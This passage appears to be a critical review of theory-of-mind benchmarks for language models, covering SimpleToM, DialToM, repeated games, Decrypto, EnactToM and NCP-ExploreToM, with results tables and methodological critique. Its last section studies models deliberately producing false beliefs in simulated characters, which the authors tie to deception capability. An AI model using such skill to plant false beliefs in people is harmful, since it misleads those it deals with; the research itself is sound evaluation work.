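They tried several kinds of help on three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and OpenAI's GPT-oss 20B. One was Gu and colleagues' reminder. Another was to put an answered behaviour question from a related story in the prompt as an example. The third, test-time training, uses the same answered question to adjust the model itself. Before each test question, the researchers make three small updates to a set of added weights, to reduce

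loss = −log [exp(s_correct) / Σ exp(s_option)]

Here s is the log-probability the model gives an answer option, and the sum runs over all options. The loss falls as the correct answer becomes more probable relative to the others. The model then answers the test question, and the researchers reset the weights before the next question.

| Help given to Llama 3.1 8B | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
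|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 100% | 32.7% | 38.3% |
| Reminder | 99.2% | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| Answered example | 99.4% | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| Test-time training | 99.2% | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Reminder and test-time training | 99.8% | 69.7% | 33.7% |

Most of the improvement in behaviour came from the reminder, and training added another 6.5 points. No method raised Llama's judgment score to 50%. The answered example more than doubled its behaviour score but nearly halved its judgment score. Qwen's behaviour score also rose, from 50.7% to 60.5%, while its judgment score fell from 74.0% to 45.4%. GPT-oss improved on both, though its judgment score only went from 3.1% to 26.8%. The examples were all behaviour questions, which may be why they helped more consistently with behaviour.

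The size of the gap also depends on how researchers ask for and score the answers. Gu and colleagues had models reply with a letter, while Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer texts. Qwen scored 23.4% on judgment in the first study and 74.0% in the second, while Llama scored 54.6% and 26.2%. Qwen's gap was 52 points in the first study and 21 in the second, and Llama's was 42 and 72. A large gap on SimpleToM appears in both studies, but neither gives a reliable measure of its size for a particular model.

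### Smaller gaps on other benchmarks

Saxena and colleagues also calculated the gap on OpenToM and on DynToM, a 2025 benchmark that follows two characters through five scenes. For OpenToM, they counted attitude questions as explicit and first-order multi-hop questions as applied. For DynToM, the explicit questions are about a character's state of mind in one scene, and the applied ones are about how those states affect each other or change over time.

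| Model | SimpleToM gap | OpenToM gap | DynToM gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 5.2 | 13.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.0 | 8.5 | −7.3 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 63.6 | −0.8 | 4.9 |

A negative number means the model did better on the applied questions. The models did badly on both kinds of question (GPT-oss got about 35% on each in OpenToM), so these small gaps are not a sign of skill. OpenToM's multi-hop questions also differ from SimpleToM's applied ones, because none is about what a character will do.

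Hi-ToM has no such split, so the researchers report only overall accuracy. The next table shows how much the scores on Hi-ToM and OpenToM rose with help. For these benchmarks, the model could get up to four answered questions about the same story, and test-time training used those same questions.

| Benchmark and model | No help | Examples from the same story | Examples from other stories | Test-time training |
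|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM, Llama | 41.4% | 60.3% | 42.5% | 54.4% |
| Hi-ToM, Qwen | 40.7% | 60.6% | 48.2% | 40.7% |
| Hi-ToM, GPT-oss | 32.6% | 39.5% | 29.3% | 47.3% |
| OpenToM, Llama | 42.5% | 56.4% | 48.5% | 43.1% |
| OpenToM, Qwen | 40.5% | 60.4% | 42.3% | 40.5% |
| OpenToM, GPT-oss | 35.6% | 28.9% | 27.8% | 36.0% |

On Hi-ToM, Llama gained 19 points from examples about the same story but only one from examples about other stories. A likely reason is that the answer to one Hi-ToM question often matches the answer to another about the same story, so the examples can reveal it. Test-time training has the same weakness. Training Llama on the story texts without any answers left its score at 41.4%.

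Saxena and colleagues accept that improvement with help doesn't prove that a model already had the knowledge, since the help may have supplied it. Qwen got only 42.2% on DynToM even with a table of the correct mental states for each scene, but this doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because another way of presenting the table might have worked better.

The evidence that models have an ability they don't use is strongest for behaviour prediction on SimpleToM, where the reminder contains only the model's own answer to a question it can already handle. The reminder also worked on much larger models in Gu and colleagues' study. The evidence on judgment is more mixed, because the reminder alone left most models near or below chance. Saxena and colleagues tested three models, all with 20 billion parameters or fewer, so the results on the other remedies may not apply to the largest models.

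### Forecasting real conversations

SimpleToM's stories are invented and very short. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real conversations between people, cut into passages of about 200 words. The conversations are counselling sessions, exchanges between a person in distress and a supporter, or attempts by one person to persuade another to give to charity.

In the naming task, the model reads a passage and answers a four-option question about one speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust in the other person. In the forecasting task, it sees only a description of all six mental states and chooses which of four continuations comes next. The task omits the passage so that the model can't simply pick the continuation that best fits the topic. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and the wrong continuations.

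Twenty-two paid checkers reviewed the questions to make sure each had one correct answer. The researchers kept 83% of the naming questions but only 54% of the forecasting ones, on which the checkers agreed much less. A professional counsellor then answered a sample of 20 forecasting questions and got them all right, while one of the researchers, an expert in coding dialogues, got 16. With so few questions, even the counsellor's perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 83%.

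The table shows averages over the three kinds of conversation. For the last column, the researchers replaced the wrong continuations with passages from unrelated parts of the dialogues.

| Model | Naming | Forecasting | Forecasting, unrelated wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 84% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 29% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 16% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98% | 11% | 81% |
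| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 11% | 64% |

Apart from Gemini 3 Pro, these models could use the description to find a continuation on the right topic, but not to choose between similar ones. Most of them scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so something drew them towards the wrong options. Perhaps GPT-4o's continuations match its own descriptions more closely than real speech does. Yadav and colleagues accept that traces of GPT-4o's style may remain in the options. The counsellor's score shows that a person can still find the right answers, at least in that sample.

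The drop from naming to forecasting also doesn't cleanly measure the gap between explicit and applied questions, because DialToM removes the conversation at the same time as it changes the question. SimpleToM shows the model the story for all three questions. In DialToM, models did better as the researchers restored more of the conversation. Yadav and colleagues take this as a sign of shortcuts based on topic, but what people have just said is also legitimate evidence about what they will say next.

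To check that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't memorised the conversations, the researchers changed the descriptions to contradict the original ones, so that "none of the above" became the right answer. Gemini 3 Pro chose it 80–95% of the time. But Mistral 24B, which had got at most 8% of the original forecasts right, chose it 97–99% of the time. A model that tends to choose "none of the above" would do well on this test, so it is weak evidence of how Gemini 3 Pro succeeds.

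The researchers also gave Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning to Mistral 24B, whose score on the counselling conversations rose from 6% to 60%. GPT-5's reasoning raised the score only to 7%. They had removed the option letters, but Gemini 3 Pro's text still included its reasons for rejecting the other continuations. Mistral may therefore have been following a worked answer rather than learning how to forecast.

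Yadav and colleagues call the forecasting task a test of functional theory of mind, but other researchers use that term for how well a model's own actions suit the person it is dealing with. In DialToM, as in SimpleToM, the model only answers questions about other people. It might correctly predict that a client will start to talk about their drinking, but it never has to reply to that client.

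## From predicting a partner to adapting to one

An assistant that correctly predicts a person's behaviour still has to choose its own actions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat these as separate abilities. Literal theory of mind is accuracy in predicting another agent's behaviour or mental states, while functional theory of mind is how well the model's own actions suit that agent. They call most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models "broken" because the tests measure only literal theory of mind. By these definitions, even SimpleToM's applied questions measure literal theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the same split a "knowing-doing gap".

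### Prediction error and regret

Suppose a model plays T rounds of a game with a partner. The partner's actions are a₁ to a_T, and the model's predictions of them are â₁ to â_T. Riemer and colleagues define

literal loss = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

Here φ specifies what the model predicts, such as the actions or the beliefs behind them, and D measures how far the predictions are from the truth. In their experiments, the model predicts the actions, and D is the percentage it gets wrong.

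They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward a player loses compared with the best response to this partner:

regret = Σ (r*_t − r_t)

The sum runs over the T rounds, where r_t is the model's reward in round t and r*_t is what the best strategy against this partner would have earned. Dividing by T gives the loss per round.

The researchers also calculate what the regret would have been if the model had always played the best response to its own predictions. If the actual regret is much higher, the extra regret comes from the model's failure to act on its predictions rather than from bad predictions.

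### A partner who always plays rock

The models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that repeated one move throughout. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, the best response is always paper, which earns 1 point per round. A player who chooses at random wins, ties and loses equally often, so it averages 0 points per round, 1 point less than the best response.

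To get a prediction, the researchers gave the model a written history of the game that ended just before the partner's latest move and compared the probabilities it assigned to the three moves. The table shows some of the results.

| Player | Correct predictions | Actual loss per round | Loss per round if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
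| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Llama 2 70B, without chat training | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.973 | 0.056 |

Llama 2 70B Chat finished only about 14 points ahead after 100 rounds, but would have finished about 88 points ahead if it had acted on its own predictions. The 0.119 in the last column follows from its error rate. Against rock, a player who wrongly expects scissors plays rock and ties, scoring 1 point less than with paper. A player who wrongly expects paper plays scissors and loses, scoring 2 points less. The average shortfall is 1.5 points, and Llama's predictions were wrong 7.9% of the time, which gives 0.079 × 1.5 = 0.119. The other 0.738, or 86% of its actual loss, came from not acting on its predictions.

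The tabular learner is a short program that keeps a table of how well each of its moves has scored. Untried moves start with high estimated scores, so the program soon tries them all and then settles on the best. It started without the rules, yet it lost only about 8 points in 100 rounds.

The language models tended to choose the three moves about equally often. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching alone. Nobody can exploit a player who plays this way, but that player also can't exploit a partner who never changes. Some researchers argue that AI agents should aim for such equilibria. Riemer and colleagues accept this for settings where every agent plays optimally, but people often don't, and models will mostly deal with people.

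### Other games, prompts and models

Riemer and colleagues then tested two more games. In the battle of the sexes, the players earn points only if they choose the same option. One option gives 10 points to the first player and 7 to the second, and the other gives the reverse. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing.

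The next table shows how much the newer Llama 3 70B Instruct lost per round against partners that always repeated the same move.

| Prompt | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.444 | 1.391 | 0.996 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.213 | 2.475 | 0.892 |
| Chain-of-thought with three worked examples | 0.121 | 0.526 | 2.773 |
| The prompt states the partner's next move | 0.238 | 1.343 | 0.839 |
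| The same, with a request to maximise points | 0.153 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
| Tabular learner, for comparison | 0.083 | 0.211 | 0.086 |

No prompt worked well in all three games. Even with the partner's actual next move in the prompt, Llama 3 did worse than the tabular learner, which had to learn everything by trial and error. In the battle of the sexes, Llama 3 only had to pick the same letter as the partner, but it failed to do so in roughly one round in six. Giving Mixtral its own prediction before it chose a move didn't close the gap either.

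A partner that reacts to the model's moves is harder to play against. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the partner always played the move that would have beaten the model's previous one. A model can win every round by predicting that move, but Llama 3, Mixtral and Mistral Large 2 all lost between 0.9 and 1.6 per round, which is about the same as random play or worse.

The most recent model in the study was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1, meaning it was trained on R1's outputs. Against a fixed partner in rock-paper-scissors, it lost only 0.074 per round, slightly less than the tabular learner. But it predicted the partner's move correctly only 63.7% of the time, and it would have lost 0.544 per round by acting on those predictions. So a model can play well but still predict its partner's moves poorly when asked. Against the reactive partner, it lost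 0.906 per round and got 38.6% of the predictions right, barely better than guessing.

The paper also reports that this model lost 4.789 points per round in the prisoner's dilemma against a partner that copied its previous move. The printed payoffs make that figure impossible, because over 100 rounds the worst possible play averages about 5 points per round and the best about 8.

### Is this a failure of theory of mind?

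Llama 3's trouble with a known next move may have nothing to do with other minds. Once the partner's move is in the prompt, the model only has to read a short list of payoffs and choose the largest. The researchers suspect that long prompts are part of the problem. When they removed the payoffs and left the history of play, the loss in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 0.767 to 0.241, which points to a weakness in decision-making.

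Riemer and colleagues argue that when psychologists test whether someone can predict others, they assume the person will also use the prediction when deciding what to do. This assumption isn't safe for a model, so its score on a prediction test is weak evidence of how it will act. They concede that prediction alone may be enough if a model only gives insights to a person who then decides.

The reply gives a good reason to test behaviour directly rather than rely on a literal score, but it doesn't make low regret a sign of theory of mind. The tabular learner had the lowest regret in the first table, and it only recorded which of its moves worked. It would have played the same way against a machine with no mental states. Riemer and colleagues accept this consequence because they define the ability by the problem it solves, not by how an agent solves it.

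Regret is also calculated as if the model's own points were the only goal. If a partner always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, the best response is to defect every time, and a model that cooperates instead loses 2 points per round. Riemer and colleagues included other games partly to rule out kindness as an explanation for the results. Kindness can't explain the losses in the battle of the sexes, where neither player scores if they fail to match.

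The games are tiny, which makes it easy to calculate the best response exactly but hard to know whether the results carry over to a conversation or a shared project. Benchmarks such as EnactToM (2026) use larger tasks.

Most of the models were also old by the time the paper appeared, and newer ones have done better in repeated games. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), GPT-5 played against opponents with different levels of strategic sophistication. A player at each level reasons one step further than one at the level below, so the right reply is to reason exactly one step further than the opponent. This was GPT-5's most common response to every kind of opponent, while agents based on a DeepSeek model showed no sign of adapting their beliefs. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Google's Gemini adapted well to changing conditions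 in prisoner's dilemma tournaments. In *Readable Minds* (2026), poker agents learned to exploit specific opponents, but only if they had memory that lasted between hands.

So the best current models probably don't fail against a partner who always plays rock. Action is still worth testing separately, because a model can do well at either prediction or action and poorly at the other. The distilled reasoning model showed this mismatch in the opposite direction.

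Scores from games must also be interpreted carefully. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) examined 1,855 games and found that the main threats to measurement were invalid responses and how the prompt framed the game. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) therefore scores a model's forecasts separately from its winnings, using opponents that change their play according to known rules.

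### Decrypto: hints for a friend but not for an eavesdropper

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can do well without considering what the partner knows. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) wanted a game where this would be much harder, so they adapted a board game about secret codes in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*.

Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Eve, their opponent, doesn't know them. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits, for example 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each keyword with those numbers. She might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and Eve each guess the code, and then everyone sees the answer. Eve now knows that "Zeus" belongs to keyword 3, so if Alice later says "lightning", Eve can guess that it does too. Eve wins once she has guessed two codes or Bob has missed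 two. Alice and Bob win if they get through eight turns.

Alice therefore needs hints that are clear to someone who knows the keywords and obscure to someone who has seen only the earlier hints. Lupu and colleagues express this as

utility = β log P(listener finds the code) + ε log(1 − P(Eve finds the code))

The listener in the formula knows the keywords and takes the hints at face value. The weights β and ε reflect how damaging a missed code or an interception would be on that turn. Suppose both weights are 1. An obvious set of hints gives the listener a 95% chance of success and Eve a 60% chance, while a subtler set gives them 80% and 30%. Multiplying the listener's chance of success by Eve's chance of failure gives 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 for the obvious hints and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for the subtle ones, so Alice should choose the subtle ones. Bob can decode better if he uses second-order reasoning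 to realise that Alice is avoiding hints she thinks Eve would understand.

The researchers tried to make everything else about the game easy. It needs no arithmetic, spatial reasoning or tracking of objects between containers, and the prompts are short. During training, language models learn which words go together, so hints should suit them well. Even Llama 3.1 8B could follow the rules. The 680 possible keywords form over 8.8 billion sets of four, which makes memorising games impractical. The researchers tried 625 combinations of prompts with two Llama models and found that model size mattered more than wording.

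### Comparisons with word lists and people

For comparison, Lupu and colleagues wrote a simple program based on word embeddings, lists of numbers that are closer together for words used in similar ways. Alice picks a hint at random from the 16 words closest to a keyword, excluding any that are closer to another keyword, and Bob matches each hint to the nearest keyword. If both use the same embeddings, Bob never makes a mistake. Teams of these programs outperformed every team of language models tested.

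This comparison overstates the program's ability, because Alice and Bob agree on a method in advance and can share the same associations between words. They don't need to work out how a partner thinks, and they do badly when a partner thinks differently. In one set of embeddings, "oil" is the 50th closest word to "fire", while in another it isn't among the closest thousand.

The researchers also recorded ten games in which pairs of people played against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve. They then replayed the human hints with a model in Bob's place. Two missed codes end a game, so the maximum across the ten games is twenty.

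| Bob | Missed codes in ten games | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 11 | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 12.7 | 17% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 18.7 | 7% | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 0% | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on ExploreToM | 20 | 0% | 2.5 |
| Word embeddings (GloVe) | 20 | 0% | 3.1 |

Claude came closest to the human players. The version of Llama trained on ExploreToM's stories did no better than the original and lost sooner, so the training that raised its scores on ToMi and Hi-ToM didn't help it interpret a human partner's hints. This result covers only one small model, but few studies directly test whether gains on story benchmarks carry over to a game.

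Ten games is a small sample, and replaying recorded games removes part of the interaction. A person who saw Bob miss "Zeus" might choose plainer hints next time, but the recorded Alice wrote her hints for a different partner. The results show how well models interpret human hints, but not how well a person and a model would adjust to each other.

### When Alice forgets what Eve can't see

Lupu and colleagues also built two psychology experiments into the game. Like the story of the popcorn bag labelled "chocolate", one adapts the unexpected-contents test, but it also asks about the player's own earlier belief. After Eve guesses the four keywords, the researchers reveal them and ask, in separate prompts, what Eve thought they were before and what a second interceptor would think they were.

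In the easy version, any answer other than the true keywords passes, and most models did well. In the strict version, the answer has to match Eve's original guess, and no model passed more than 10% of the time. The strict version is demanding, though, because the model can't see its earlier guess and has to come up with the same four words again, even though a second interceptor could reasonably have guessed different ones.

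The other experiment tests perspective taking. After Alice gives her hints, the model playing her has to predict Eve's guess. In one game the keywords were hill, library, material and marriage, and the hints on the first turn were "slope", "ceremony" and "fabric". Eve did not know the keywords and had no earlier hints, so she could only guess among 24 codes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the four keywords among the things Eve knew and predicted that she would get the code right. OpenAI's o1 made the same prediction in this game, and again with similar hints when the prompt stressed that Eve did not know the keywords. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, correctly noted that Eve's guess would probably be random.

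Every model except Llama predicted an interception on almost every turn, although Eve succeeded on only about 52% of them. A model that always expects Eve to guess the code correctly will predict her exact guess about 52% of the time, and Llama scored lower on this measure. Scoring the models only on her exact guess would therefore have favoured those with the worse account of what Eve knew. Their predictions were also inconsistent with their play, because if Alice expected Eve to work out the code, she should have given different hints.

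Lupu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are significantly worse at these tasks than older models. They suspect that training on problems with definite answers makes models reluctant to predict a random guess, but they haven't tested this. The comparison depends heavily on one older model, Llama 3.1 70B, and the reasoning models date from 2024 and early 2025. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning summary of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* compares the models' gaps to those of children under five. That fits Claude's mistake about Eve, but the models also play a passable game of coded hints, which children under five don't.

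### Choosing the same word without talking

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) removes communication altogether. Its game uses Schelling points, which are choices people settle on without talking because each expects the other to pick them. For example, two friends who lose each other in a station might both go to the big clock.

In the game, two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win only if they choose the same word. In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon see "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what they know about each other.

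| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It suits both of them |
| Only the tailor knows the other's profession, and both know this | Scalpel | The surgeon can't aim for a tailor's word, so the tailor has to adapt |
| Neither knows the other's profession, and both know this | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

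Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten such scenarios. Two players picking at random would both choose the expected word only about 6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in nearly every game in which at least one player knew the other's profession. Most other models did so in only 20–30% of games when just one player knew, usually because the model playing the tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches" as if the surgeon knew its profession. When neither player knew, most models almost never chose the expected word unless prompted to consider what the other player knew, and even Gemini struggled without that instruction.

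The models' written reasoning helps separate literal from functional failures. In many failed games, models ignored or misstated what the other player knew. In others, they described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose the wrong word. Llama 2 failed in a similar way when it predicted rock but didn't play paper.

"Stitches" is also a sensible choice when neither player knows the other's profession. It goes with both "fabric" and "scalpel", so two players who noticed this could both choose it instead of "bicycle". Rocca and colleagues count such a match separately from success, although the players were told only to choose the same word. The researchers haven't yet tested people, so nobody knows how often human pairs would choose "bicycle". Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning, which may have given it an advantage. And because every model played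 with a copy of itself, both players tended to make the same associations, as Decrypto's word-embedding teams did. A stranger's associations might be quite different.

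## Tasks that require acting on what others know

In rock-paper-scissors and Decrypto, the rules determine when a player acts and limit what it can do. An agent working with others on a longer task has to decide whom to inform, when, and what to leave out. If it acts badly, it may lack theory of mind or fail to use it, as with SimpleToM's applied questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* also considers a third possibility, that a model understands its partner correctly but doesn't use that understanding to choose an action. Longer tasks also add more ordinary causes of failure, such as a bad plan, a forgotten message or a misused tool.

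### Household tasks with private information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks set in simulated 3D houses, nearly all for two or three agents. The agents share a vague description of the task, such as getting the house ready for an inspection. Each agent also has private facts, such as which cabinet an object belongs on or which room the agent may not enter. Every task limits the rooms agents can use and the number of messages they can send, and 57% also limit who can message whom. In half the tasks, each agent also has a private goal.

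The researchers write each goal in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Some parts of a goal are physical, such as a cabinet being open. Others use an operator K, where K₁(φ) means that agent 1 knows the fact φ. This becomes true once agent 1 has seen φ or received a message about it. One goal combines three requirements:

on(bowl, table) and K₀(K₁(on(bowl, table))) and open(cabinet)

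The goal requires that the bowl be on the table, that agent 0 know that agent 1 knows this, and that the cabinet be open. A program computes a goal's depth by counting its nested Ks, which gives this one a depth of two. The count includes agent 0's own knowledge, so agent 0 has to consider only one other mind. The tasks go up to depth three. Juneja and colleagues checked 50 tasks by hand and found only one in which the outermost agent could simply have gone and looked.

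### Checking that a task has a solution

Ordinary planning programs don't handle knowledge, so a compiler turns each K statement into a plain fact that is either true or false, such as "agent 1 knows the bowl is on the table". It also adds actions for observing and informing, and each informing action uses up a message. A planner then searches for a sequence that achieves everything. For the bowl task, with two messages available, the printed solution is:

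1. Agent 1 puts the bowl on the table.
2. Agent 1 sees it there and so knows where it is.
3. Agent 1 tells agent 0 that the bowl is on the table.
4. Agent 1 tells agent 0 that it knows this.
5. Another agent opens the cabinet.

People would need only one message, because someone who says where the bowl is normally also knows where it is. The planner also has access to every agent's private facts, so its plan proves that a solution exists, but not that agents with partial information could find it.

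A second check runs each task with all private facts revealed to everyone, and rejects any that the agents still fail. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were impossible even with full information. The check removes tasks that agents fail because they can't find or carry things. But revealing everything removes most of the need to plan messages and remember who has heard what, so a failure in the normal version could come from any of these demands.

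Two language models also judge each task, partly to check that the private facts don't include instructions on whom to tell. When the researchers relaxed this rule, the success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Deciding whom to tell is therefore part of the difficulty, but agents still failed more than half the time even with this help.

### A picture frame on the wrong cabinet

In one task, a picture frame has to go on cabinet 43 in the kitchen. Agent 0 knows this but is not allowed to enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows that the frame is in the closet but is not allowed to enter the closet. Agent 2 knows neither fact at first but is the only one who can both fetch and deliver the frame. Agent 0 should therefore start by passing on the cabinet's number.

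Instead, it spent the first four turns looking for objects. On turn 5, agent 1 guessed and told agent 2 to use cabinet 40. Agent 2 put the frame there on turn 10, and agent 1 then announced that all the goals were complete. Agent 0 first mentioned cabinet 43 on turn 16, when it was too late to move the frame.

Juneja and colleagues conclude that agent 0 failed to anticipate agent 1's guess. But agent 0 may have known that its partners lacked the number and put off telling them while it finished its own jobs. Asking agent 0 on turn 4 what its partners knew would have helped settle this, but agents answer belief questions only after the task ends.

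The researchers read 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to poor coordination of knowledge. In 7 of these, an agent held back an important fact for too long. In 8, it acted without making sure a partner knew, and in 4 it wasted scarce messages. Most of the others involved private goals or a partner's restrictions.

Some of these failures may have little to do with beliefs. One agent twice asked a partner to put a bowl on a counter in a kitchen the partner was not allowed to enter. The restriction was in their shared context, so the agent may have overlooked or forgotten it. Another agent tried to message someone it could not reach, received an error naming the one partner it could reach, and later tried the first one again, which looks like poor tool use. A third closed a fridge that the shared goal required to be open, but its private goal was to have the fridge closed. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark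 built from failures of multi-agent systems, warns that some such failures are faults of protocol, tool use or design that involve no belief about a partner.

### Scores for reporting and acting

The functional score is the share of runs in which the agents achieve every physical goal. The K statements don't count towards it but supply the questions for the literal score, such as what agent 2 would say about whether a cabinet is open. The table shows both scores for single runs on the standard and hard sets.

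| Model | Standard, acting | Standard, reporting | Hard, acting | Hard, reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

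The paper's main result is that models scored 0% for acting on the hard set but 45% for reporting. The 0% is the share of tasks that a model completed in all three runs, while the 45% is an average over single runs. The models averaged 5% for acting and 45% for reporting on single runs, and 0% and 16% when they had to succeed in all three.

On the standard set, acting and reporting both average 19%, and the two Gemini models scored higher on acting than on reporting. The gap on the hard set may be due in large part to how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept tasks that a model failed when some information was private but passed when everything was revealed. For the hard set, they also based more of the new tasks on ones that models had already failed. Both steps select for failures of acting but not for wrong answers about beliefs. The scores are also less precise than the stated 150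 tasks per set would suggest, because the percentages and error margins correspond to 40 tasks.

A correct answer at the end of a run also doesn't show that the agent had the right belief when it had to act. Agent 2 could have put the frame in the wrong place, learned about cabinet 43 on turn 16, and then answered a question about the cabinet correctly.

### Producing a belief without talking

Slater and colleagues adapted ExploreToM's generator to create NCP-ExploreToM, a benchmark in which the model has to bring about characters' beliefs instead of answering questions about them. The model receives a list of goals and can move people and objects between rooms, put objects into containers or take them out, and change an object's properties. It can't tell the characters anything. They go where the model sends them and believe only what they see.

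One set of goals requires the laptop to be in reception and Olivia to be in the cafeteria, believing the laptop is in the break room. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. If the laptop moves before Olivia leaves, she sees it go and the plan fails.

The 24 basic goals cover first- and second-order beliefs about where people and objects are and what state an object is in. Each task combines up to three of these goals in one of five settings, for a total of 600 tasks. Forty people recruited online did 15 tasks each, so each task has one human attempt. The pass rates here come from the paper's counts and statistical comparisons.

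| Respondent | Only true beliefs to produce | At least one false belief to produce |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.4% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 beat people only when it had to produce a false belief. The comparison is rough, because people used a drag-and-drop picture of the rooms and first had to pass two practice tasks. In a pilot study, people did unexpectedly badly with text alone.

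The two Haiku models, which are much older, did about as well as people and GPT-5 at producing true beliefs, so they could clearly use the controls, but they almost never produced a false belief. They may have met many of the true-belief goals by doing everything in front of everybody, which requires little thought about who sees what. To produce a false belief, a model has to keep someone from seeing a particular event.

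Slater and colleagues call it a positive sign for safety that false beliefs are harder for models, since deception depends on them. For GPT-5, though, the difference is only eight points. The goals also come without any motive, so the results don't show whether a model would choose to deceive.

The five settings were a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception. Across all models, and including the question-answer versions of the tasks, the odds of success were 1.29 times as high in the hotel as in the government building, and 0.73 times as high at the wedding. Slater and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to context than people are. The evidence for this is weak on false beliefs, where GPT-5's pass rate varied between settings with a standard deviation of about four points, roughly what chance alone could produce with 88 tasks per setting.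 Its pass rate on true beliefs varied by about ten points, more than chance would easily explain.

### Does answering predict acting?

Every task also has a question-answer version. A program writes a story in which the goals come true, and the model answers a question about each part, such as where Olivia thinks the laptop is and where it really is. The model passes only if every answer is right. Comparing the two versions lets researchers check, task by task, whether a model that can answer questions about a set of beliefs can also produce those beliefs. The table gives the counts for the 440 false-belief tasks.

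| Model | Passed both versions | Passed only the questions | Passed only the acting | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 276 | 62 | 74 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 183 | 172 | 26 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 134 | 222 | 26 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 132 | 238 | 16 | 54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 44 | 1 | 395 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 32 | 0 | 408 |

The question scores separate the two Haiku models from the other four, but they don't predict how those four rank at acting. Of the four, Gemini scored highest on the questions (84.1%) and lowest at acting, while GPT-5 scored lowest on the questions (76.8%) and was best at acting by more than 30 points.

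The next table shows how often each of the four acted successfully, depending on whether it had passed the questions for the same task.

| Model | Success at acting after passing the questions | Success at acting after failing the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.5% | 30.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37.6% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7% | 22.9% |

Every model was slightly more likely to produce the beliefs when it had answered all the questions correctly. Even then, Gemini failed to produce them in 64% of cases. GPT-5 produced them in nearly three-quarters of the tasks where it had got a question wrong.

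Slater and colleagues measure the link with what they call normalised failure lift, which simplifies to

lift = 1 − P(success at acting | failed the questions) / P(success at acting)

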